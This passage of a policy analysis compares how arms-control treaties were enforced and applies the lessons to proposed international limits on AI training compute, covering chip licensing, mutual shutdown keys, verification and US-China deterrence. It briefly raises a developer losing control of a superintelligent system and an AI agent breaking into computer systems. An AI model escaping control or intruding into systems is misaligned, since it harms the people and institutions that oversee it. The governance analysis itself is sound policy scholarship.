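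American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably a year or more after construction began. Former Soviet officials say the government first chose a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, but abandoned it because building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. They expected the United States to discover the radar quickly and to treat it as a technical violation.

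In the treaty's consultative commission, Soviet delegates said that the radar would track objects in space and that nobody could judge it before it began to operate. After Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, Soviet leaders seem to have dropped the first argument in private and tried to bargain instead:

- From October 1985 they offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain.
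- In 1988 they offered to dismantle the radar's equipment if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty.
- In September 1988 they offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research.

The United States insisted that the radar be demolished. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a "clear violation". Demolition was slow. By February 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five, and the United States had agreed in principle that Russia could turn what remained into a furniture factory.

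Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. The United States did persist, but it threatened little and never adopted a response aimed at the radar itself. President Reagan declared in March 1987 that compliance with existing agreements was essential before any new ones, yet he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December while the radar was still standing. In 1988, however, the United States said it could not conclude a strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar.

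The American demand hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, but the Soviet government changed a great deal, which suggests that the reversal depended more on what Gorbachev wanted than on any new pressure. Reciprocity probably still played a part. Reagan was pursuing a nationwide missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the ABM Treaty was an obstacle to it. As early as 1986, Gorbachev had asked for both sides to promise not to leave the treaty. Washington never seriously threatened to withdraw, but the Soviet Union would have lost far more from an American withdrawal than it could gain from one unfinished radar.

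### The Russian missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides had destroyed theirs by 1991, and inspections ended ten years later.

In 2013 the Obama administration privately told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles too. The United States withheld many details to protect its intelligence sources and did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017, so in the meantime Russia could complain that it did not know what it was accused of.

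American officials later said how they thought Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each flight could pass as lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia gave the range as 480 kilometres and put the missile on display in January 2019. The United States did not attend because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at it.

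The United States said that Russia had begun deploying the 9M729 missile by early 2017. That December the Trump administration restricted trade with two Russian companies and began research, which the INF Treaty permitted, on a missile of its own. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia followed, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia kept the 9M729, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended.

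The threat of release from the treaty had little force here because neither government valued the bargain as it had in 1987. Putin had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. China, which had never joined, had a large force of these missiles, and American planners wanted some of their own for Asia. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

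Brad Roberts, in a chapter of Albertson's *Aligning Arms Control with the New Security Environment* (2024), observes that Moscow chose covert noncompliance with several treaties over formal withdrawal. This is the better choice for a government that wants a banned weapon, as long as the other side remains bound. For at least two years, Russia was deploying the missile while the United States had no land-based equivalent.

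### New START

New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the US State Department declared Russia noncompliant. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

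The United States responded with small reciprocal steps. In March it stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces. In June it also stopped reporting the movements of missiles and launchers, withheld data from flight tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It promised to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance.

Russia never returned to compliance with New START. The US countermeasures denied it information, but it had already given up its right to inspect, so it presumably did not value that information highly. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, and they seem largely to have done so, though the State Department thought that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024.

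New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, and Trump told a reporter the idea sounded good (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States had not replied by the deadline (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty and said the old one was being "grossly violated" (Bloomberg Government, *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate*, 2026).

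Very little has replaced the treaty. Hours after it expired, the Pentagon said the two countries would restore high-level military talks (The Moscow Times, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). At the start of December, there were still no negotiations on limits (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

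### The overweight ships of the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. It fixed the total battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Several navies built ships, including the *Atago* and the *Gorizia*, that were heavier than announced.

By one account, the most extreme case was the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95% heavier than announced. The ship did not break the treaty, because Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, before construction began in November 1937.

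The actual violations were harder to see and mattered less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a 1932 British Admiralty paper on what a navy could learn about its rivals without inspections. Spies and newspapers could count ships and identify the size of their guns, but could not detect a small excess in tonnage. The Admiralty thought this tolerable because a large excess would soon become obvious. British dockyard staff reportedly discovered the *Gorizia*'s true weight when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, and Britain did not retaliate.

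Responding in kind would have meant building overweight cruisers too, which would have cost money and endangered a battleship cap that was saving every party far more. Release from the treaty limits also offered the United States little, because for years Congress did not fund all the ships that the naval treaties allowed.

The treaty's successor made reciprocity more flexible. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to keep the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, with a clause that let them exceed it if a country outside the agreement did so. Japan refused to say what it was building, and in June 1938 the three raised the limit to 45,000 tons but kept the rest of the treaty.

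### When reciprocity has worked

| Treaty | Response to the violation | Did the conduct change? | What became of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Protests; refusal to conclude a strategic arms treaty | Yes, after six years | Lasted until the United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Trade restrictions, then withdrawal | No | Ended in 2019 |
| New START | Matching cuts in data and access | No, though the limits largely held | Expired in 2026 |
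| Washington Naval Treaty | None | No | Lapsed in 1936 after Japan gave notice |

Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended with the violator back in compliance. Comparing it with the other cases suggests some conditions that matter, though one success cannot prove that they do.

The rivals need to be roughly equal, or at least both able to compete if the treaty ends. A state that is far behind may see an arms limit as a way to keep it there. Japan left the naval treaties because Britain and the United States would not grant it parity. China now has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. China has little reason to accept limits at its current level. A state that is far ahead may not fear the treaty's collapse, because it expects to win the race that follows.

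The injured state also needs a long enough response window, which is the period between the start of a violation and the point at which the violator's gain becomes decisive. At Krasnoyarsk the window was very long, because the radar was still unfinished after six years of argument and one radar could not defend a country. The United States took more than five years to answer the 9M729 by leaving the treaty. It could wait that long because it had plenty of missiles on ships and aircraft. The same delay would have been disastrous with a weapon that could decide a war within months.

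Finally, both sides must want to keep what the treaty gives them, though their reasons can differ. Many Americans valued the ABM Treaty because they thought mutual vulnerability made war less likely. Koch and colleagues cite a study of Soviet decision-making which found that this theory played no role in Moscow, and that officials there wanted to avoid a race in missile defences so they could spend more on offensive missiles. The treaty served both purposes, so both sides had a reason to keep it.

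Sceptics doubt that rivals often share even this much. The strategist Colin Gray called it a paradox that the states with the greatest need for arms control are the least able to agree on it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expresses similar doubt that hostile governments will limit the capabilities they consider critical to their aims. The ABM Treaty is a partial counterexample, since the Soviet Union gave up a national missile defence and later demolished a radar to comply. But missile defence was a lower priority for the Soviet military.

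### What release cannot do

Leaving a treaty in response to a violation hurts the injured state as well as the violator, so a government that values the treaty has a reason to put up with the violation. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington is slow to act on noncompliance and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF dispute fits this description, but it is less clear that a faster exit would have helped, because Russia could then have deployed the missile openly from 2014.

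The injured state can instead suspend its compliance temporarily, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. The United States took this milder course with its countermeasures under New START, which was possible because the treaty consisted of many separate duties, some of which a government could suspend quickly. Suspending part of a ban on a class of missile is much harder, because a state that has destroyed its missiles needs years to make new ones.

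Iklé's objection to restorative measures also applies to reciprocity, because releasing the injured state from its obligations leaves a cheat no worse off than it would have been without a treaty, and perhaps better off. If the treaty is worth almost nothing to the violator, the injured state has to threaten a loss outside the treaty, as the United States did in 1988 over strategic arms.

### When inspections endanger the state that admits them

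Reciprocity depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. Rivals seldom agree to full openness, although in principle it should be easy to arrange. By the reasoning Vaynman sets out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), if each side could see everything, neither could gain even a temporary advantage by cheating, because the other would respond at once with its own build-up.

Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one state might secretly build a new weapon while another watches it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A finished weapon reveals itself, so the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Some agreement that relies only on outside observation is possible if

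δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the watching state could offer to reward compliance. W is the value of the new weapon to the cheating state, compared with being caught; k is the cost of the effort; and δ is the discount factor.

If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, a cheating state has a 55% chance of losing the agreement's benefits in each period. If better technology raises λ to 0.2, that chance rises only to 60%, while the expected gain from the weapon doubles. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

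Inspections would raise τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no other effect, the two states could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. If the watching state learns enough, it would rather attack than keep the agreement, so the other state refuses to let inspectors in. No agreement can work when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe for the inspected state.

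This trade-off helps explain why the powers between the wars limited battleships but not armies or air forces. States could count each other's battleships without inspectors, but factories for civil aircraft could switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspections would expose how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

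The same difficulty affected nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting.

The INF negotiations show that careful design can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor outside a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman suggest other remedies, including better satellites and neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying. The neutrality of inspectors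 can be compromised, however, as when American intelligence reportedly infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Daley objects to treating verification as a purely technical problem. Instruments can measure the chance of missing a violation, but politicians decide how large a chance is acceptable, and opponents of a treaty can always demand more certainty. A government may also cite security risks when it wants to escape a treaty for other reasons. When Putin suspended New START, he said it was absurd for Americans to ask to inspect Russian bases while the West was helping Ukraine attack them. The danger was plausible, but Russia also wanted to put pressure on the United States over the war.

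In her later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and asks why rivals sometimes accept intrusive monitoring. She argues that they do so when they are uncertain whether the other side will cheat, especially after political upheaval there. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. If it starts to doubt this, an agreement may be worth the risk, provided that inspections protect it in case the rival does cheat. She thinks such doubts in both Washington and Moscow in 1987 probably made the INF Treaty possible.

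## How limits on AI compute and training runs would be enforced

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the gate of a missile factory and check what came out. A limit on AI development would need inspectors inside the building, because a data centre that is training a banned model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several agreements to limit AI development. Most explain in detail how to catch a violator, but far fewer explain how to respond to a violation.

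### What an agreement would regulate

The proposals focus on chips because they are easier to monitor than ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Inspectors who know how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can estimate the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A cap on FLOP is a substitute for a cap on a model's capabilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training.

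The most detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Their draft sets these limits:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
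| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The draft would give governments 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because they would let a developer do more with the same chips.

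Other proposals would ban training runs only above a much higher threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that four specified a threshold, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the strictest of these proposals would have banned it, while the loosest would have allowed a run about 300 times larger.

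### Minor and grave breaches

Some breaches would probably be accidents. A university that put three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the 16-chip limit. A company might underestimate how long a training run would take, or a government might miss the 120-day deadline, as the United States and Russia missed theirs for destroying chemical weapons. A managerialist would answer all of these with a correction and a new timetable.

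A secret data centre, falsified records or a run far above the cap would be a grave violation, since each takes planning and has no innocent explanation. Cases between these and minor violations would be harder to judge. For example, a developer could split one large run into many pieces below the cap, each of which would look lawful on its own, as Russia's tests of the 9M729 missile did.

How far a training run exceeds the compute limit is a poor guide to how serious the breach is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft would let anyone train it without permission. A small run that uses a new method could therefore matter more than a large one that uses an old method.

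Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any unauthorised development beyond the limits would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, however minor the breach. That is reasonable for a hidden data centre but very harsh on a university that exceeds the limits. Acton's similar proposal for the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserved the presumption of bad intent for the most serious deliberate breaches, and an AI agreement would benefit from the same restriction.

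### From a refused permit to an air strike

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy for the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would do work similar to the IAEA's.

Much of the enforcement happens before anyone has broken a rule. Before allowing a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body can also reject a run if it lacks enough access to the data, and can order a pause if the model starts to show worrying abilities. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

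A party that suspects a breach first files a complaint. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

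Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft treats them as a last resort, after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless time is short. A state that takes such action must publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate. In Iklé's terms this is closer to restoration than to punishment, because the aim is to end the dangerous work, though the government targeted would presumably see little difference.

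The procedure has a serious weakness when the accused is the United States or China. The Council acts only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its own territory. Permanent members of the UN Security Council have the same protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model their draft's inspections, gives an accused state no such power.

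Parties can get around this veto by taking Protective Actions. A party may act on "credible evidence", which it judges for itself, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But the Council would again need consensus to condemn the action, so the state that took it could block any criticism. The draft therefore offers a few days of consultation followed by self-help in disputes between the two leading powers. It would be much stronger against other countries, since the United States and China could act together against any of them. That would divide the parties into two classes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

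Both inspectors must approve a declared training run, so each power can veto the other's runs but cannot use its veto to protect its own. However, the draft does not require inspectors to give a reason for refusing, so either government could also deny permits in order to hold back a competitor.

### A ban without a penalty

An earlier draft is equally strict about what developers may do but has almost no penalties. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti, who was at the London AI company Conjecture at the time, also proposed banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those trained with 10²¹ FLOP or more. The ban would cover training, possessing and using these models, in both civilian and military work.

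Each government would enforce the ban at home. It would report its large concentrations of chips and regularly rehearse an emergency plan, for example by showing that it could stop a training run at the threshold or cut off public access to a dangerous model. Parties would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith about a new agency to verify and enforce the treaty.

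This design has the main weaknesses of two older treaties. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it relies on the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes. Its promise to negotiate would be as easy to neglect as Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Transformationalists recommend starting with light obligations, and a ban on most leading models is hardly light, though they might defend the design as a first step that brings governments together every year.

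The rehearsals are the most useful part. If a government has never practised stopping a training run and then fails to stop one, there could easily be a dispute about whether it was unable or unwilling. Regular tests would show in advance whether it is able to.

### Chips that stop themselves

Other researchers would build the limit into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button, which they compare to payroll tax, because the state collects that tax before the worker can evade it. Fines for data centres and the seizure of illegal chips would deal with violators who still broke the limit, and export controls and production quotas would restrict how many chips reached the market.

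The simplest version is an offline licence:

1. A regulator or treaty body gives each chip a budget of operations.
2. The chip counts what it uses, and slows down sharply or stops when the budget runs out.
3. The owner applies for a new licence, which can arrive on a physical device, so the chip need not be online.
4. The authority renews the licence or refuses, for instance because the chip has moved to a prohibited country.

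Intel already sells processors with features it can switch on remotely after the sale. A software version of this kind of licensing could be ready within about a year, but a capable state might forge licences or strip the software out. A stronger version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, and adding up the receipts would give the total computation behind a finished model. This would help expose a training run split into pieces, but the stronger version needs several more years of research.

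Some hardware limits are already becoming less effective. One proposal would restrict the connections between chips to prevent anyone from linking enough chips for a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have since trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth once needed.

Licences have a large advantage over sanctions when the parties cannot agree, because a single veto can block sanctions but cannot stop a licence from expiring. If renewal needed the consent of both the United States and China, a veto by either would leave the violator's chips idle. The snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran agreement also made enforcement the default, which allowed UN sanctions to be restored over Russian and Chinese objections.

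The advantage depends on who issues the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues allow for either a national regulator or a treaty body, but a government that licensed its own chips would be unlikely to refuse itself one. Governments also have to trust the lock. The paper suggests publishing the design so that every party can check it, but this would not prove that a factory followed the design. A country that makes its own chips could leave the lock out of some of them.

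### Keys to each other's data centres

Rivals could go further and give each other direct control. Scher and colleagues describe three such schemes, though they left them out of their draft:

- American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres, and either side could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips would need regular approval from several countries, which could stop approving those of a state that left the agreement.
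- Governments would place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

None of these schemes needs a vote or a court, so they suit two powers that no institution can punish. The permanent switch is the purest punitivist design in this literature, but also the crudest, because its only penalty is to destroy all of a rival's AI chips. A government would hesitate to do that over a late declaration. Renewable approvals would allow a partial or temporary suspension, much as the United States withheld New START data in stages.

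A switch that can disable a violator's chips could also be used against a state that has complied with the treaty. A government might use it in an unrelated war, or a thief might steal the key. The chips would by then be running software for hospitals and banks as well as research, so each side would be giving its rival a way to damage its economy. Even if both sides exchanged keys on equal terms, the country with more computing power would be risking more.

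| Proposal | Managerial parts | Punitive or coercive parts | Transformational parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | Consultation within days; revision of thresholds | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage, strikes | Voluntary disclosure in early stages |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Negotiated disputes; rehearsed emergency plans | None of its own; reports to the Security Council | Yearly meetings; promise to create an agency |
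| Pause Button | Regular revision of the cap | Refused licences, fines, seizure, trade controls | Little |
| Mutual keys | None | Shutdown or confiscation | None |

Refused permits and licences don't fit neatly into this table because the three models describe responses to a violation, while a chip that stops running at the cap prevents one kind of violation. Withholding licences is a penalty only when the parties do it in response to some other breach.

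### Research that stops at detection

Much of the technical work does not cover how to respond to violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explicitly excludes enforcement. It examines how two governments could locate each other's chips, confirm that known chips were not doing a large training run, and test each other's models. It concludes that inspectors could do a good deal immediately if governments let them in, but that most of the technical methods needed years of development.

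Koopmanschap and Barten likewise stop at detection and do not specify what response would deter a violation. They also assume that each country's domestic controls work, without asking how the United States and China would check this. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in a new field, but it leaves open the question Iklé asked about nuclear testing in 1961, and their results suggest that a response might have to be very fast.

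They found that known chips are fairly easy to control, since an inspector can always have the power cut, and that new chips are easy to track while so few factories make them. Hidden chips are the weak point, because perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work. The data they used included about 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The times below extend that calculation to larger groups of chips, assuming they work just as efficiently.

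| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How visible the site is, by Koopmanschap and Barten's account |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About four months | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment resembles a hotel's or hospital's |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites can usually find it, unless the owner hides it |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore break the cap before the accused government had to acknowledge a complaint. The breach would not necessarily be dangerous, because the cap includes a safety margin. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models beyond 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and a dangerous run would probably be far larger. But the margin shrinks each year as training methods improve.

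*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the newest work on verification, written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It examines how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that another country can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Earlier proposals contain methods that seem to fit each label, such as human inspectors, cryptographic evidence of what a chip computed, and hardware that limits what chips can do.

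Checkable claims would also help with enforcement. A claim that a named site did no training above 10²⁴ FLOP in March is either true or false, while an accusation that a rival is "racing to superintelligence" is too vague to settle. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities. Their work could make it easier to establish noncompliance, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

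### What the United States and China have agreed

Diplomacy on AI is at a much earlier stage. The current talks came out of a May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement.

After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, with another exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China said more loosely that the two countries could continue their dialogue. These arrangements include no verification or enforcement and restrain neither country's AI development (War on the Rocks, 2026). The article classes them as confidence-building measures, like the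 hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

Even the incident channel needed rules that did not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

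That meeting produced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as a call to keep AI under human control.

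VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, so a government accused of breaking it could deny having agreed to the wording. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which actions count as major or how much human involvement is enough. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not limit chips or training runs.

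A transformationalist could see these steps as a beginning. Scher and colleagues describe a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and a secure line between officials, then adds confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches binding limits. The 2026 arrangements resemble the start of that path. But Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

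### How far the nuclear and chemical precedents transfer

The older treaties are a good guide to counting and monitoring equipment. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for numerical limits on a dangerous activity by capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material, and similar methods could confirm that declared chips stay where they should. The chemical weapons treaty also shows that governments can open private companies to international inspectors. The reports and site visits that followed the overdue destruction of chemical weapons would need little change to deal with missed deadlines and incomplete registers.

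The comparison is weaker when inspectors have to determine what the equipment is used for. Nerve gas can be permanently destroyed, but AI chips stay in daily use, and the same chip can lawfully run an old model or unlawfully train a new one. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls to about a third every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. The 2025 draft mostly does not restrict running existing models, because Scher and colleagues doubted that the models of the time could contribute much to AI research, an assumption that is weaker now. They warned that if models could do such research, inspectors would also have to control what the models were used for, which would be much more intrusive.

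Inspection also carries the danger that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, which is that a rival can use the information it needs to check compliance to plan an attack. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared sites partly because they would then be easier to disable, so a register of those sites would also be a list of targets. Governments would already understand this risk from the bombing of Iran's safeguarded nuclear plants.

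The precedents are weakest for the response to a grave breach. The draft cites UN sanctions and air strikes on Iraq and Iran, and a computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, as precedents for Protective Actions. Neither country had a Security Council veto or nuclear weapons, and China has both. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show that a measure is feasible but do not prove that it would work. No precedent shows even that it is feasible to enforce a treaty by striking a major power's territory.

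The proposed withdrawal rule faces the same difficulty. A state could leave with a year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. This resembles Goldschmidt's proposal that a state leaving the nuclear treaty should not keep what it gained as a member. But it is much more demanding, because the United States and China would both have to surrender or disable chips they had before they joined.

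## Whether the United States and China could deter each other from breaking an AI limit

Nobody could force the United States or China to surrender its chips if it left an agreement, and each could veto a UN penalty for breaking one, so something else would have to hold them to a limit. Writers have suggested damage to a violator's reputation, shared fear of a race, each side's threats against the other's chips and data centres, and the prospect that if one side resumed development, the other would too.

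### What a broken promise would cost

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a cap on training compute agreed by China and the NATO states should eventually end. Finke hopes the parties will hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, but plans for the case in which they do not. Finke assumes, without trying to prove it, that the great powers would then face only minor material consequences for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

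Reputation matters because other states can choose whom to trade and sign treaties with. Finke notes that a good reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. A government that expected to gain machines able to do most kinds of work by breaking the limit might also expect to need its partners much less, in which case reputation would deter it least when it was most tempted to cheat.

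The United States and China also trust each other so little that neither would think much worse of the other if it caught it cheating. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American AI systems, and China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of a possible AI agreement that "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

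Reputation may affect how a state leaves an agreement more than whether it stays. Finke recommends letting parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed for a frontier data centre. A government that used this clause would keep more of its standing than one caught training in secret. But its rival could restart at the same time, so a state that wants a head start can get one only by cheating.

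### Whether shared fear is enough

Enforcement would matter less if both governments thought a race would endanger them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs of people who want the United States to race also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. Those beliefs are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Rivals would therefore have reason to attack the project before it finished. A developer that lost control of a system able to defeat any army would itself be in mortal danger. Even a controlled system would give a few people the means to take over their own country.

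One analysis concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoners' dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In the analysis's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Under these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to prefer restraint. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and that the agreement would probably need no enforcement.

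But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would show restraint. If a government thought it could control superintelligence and wanted to dominate its rivals, it might value racing alone more than mutual restraint, and the prisoners' dilemma would return. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which suggests that he does not see the situation as a trust dilemma.

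Distrust can also start a race between two frightened states. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It builds one anyway, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and regards that as just as bad as losing control. Their argument also relies on more coercion than it first appears to. They suggest that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough", which removes penalties from the treaty but keeps the threat of attack.

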